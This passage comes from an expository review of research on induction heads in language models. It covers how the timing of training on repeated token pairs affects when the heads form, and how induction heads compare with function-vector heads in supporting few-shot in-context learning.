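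The effect of repeated pairs depends on when the model trains on them. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a model with 3 million parameters on the Pile and quadrupled the weight of repeated pairs in the loss during a different 500-step window in each run. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. When the window started at step 4,000 or 5,000, they formed as early as step 5,000. Starting at step 2,000 made little difference, and the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so the timing caused the differences, but there was only one run per window.

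To explain this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly made small random changes to a snapshot's weights and recorded whether the losses on different repeated pairs rose and fell together. Early in training, the losses hardly moved together, so learning one pair did little for the others and could interfere with them. The correlation strengthened quickly as the heads began to form. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, it appeared even between random sequences that shared no tokens. We'd expect this if the model had moved from learning particular pairs to learning a general way of copying.

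The two sets of results are compatible because Chen and colleagues changed which stage the samples came from but inserted them at the same point in training, while Lee and colleagues changed when the model received the extra weight.

### Other heads and few-shot learning

All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Aoyama and colleagues trained no models with more than 350 million parameters, and the larger ones they measured all used the same batch size and context size. They tested frequency, reliability and the artificial languages only on two-layer models with contexts of 64 tokens. Chen and colleagues retrained models with up to 160 million parameters. They also inspected the top-ranked samples for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found looser repetition, such as lists of similar phrases, but did not test whether removing those samples had any effect.

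It is also unclear how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning in the usual sense, where a large model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output summarizes the task, so after "France Paris, Spain Madrid" it encodes something like "name the capital". To find such heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the insertion raised the probability of the right answer.

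Yin and Steinhardt then disabled up to 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads hurt performance far more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Some heads scored fairly high on both measures, so they repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did about as little damage as disabling random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

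The result differed for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the gap in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this gap more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as model size increased. The two measures evidently capture different abilities.

Two experiments on training data conflict, possibly because they measured in-context learning differently. Chen and colleagues, who measured it by the gap in loss, found that it improved when they sped up the formation of induction heads and worsened when they delayed it. Sabry and Belz added repeated spans to the training text and got more induction activity, but no consistent gain in in-context learning on few-shot benchmarks. More copying should help a model predict the later parts of a long text, but it doesn't necessarily help the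 model infer a task from examples.

Induction heads could still help few-shot learning develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads first behaved as induction heads and changed later, while no head changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. Disabling heads in a finished model cannot test this. To test it directly, researchers could delay the formation of induction heads during training, perhaps by removing the samples that most influence it, and check whether function-vector heads also form later.
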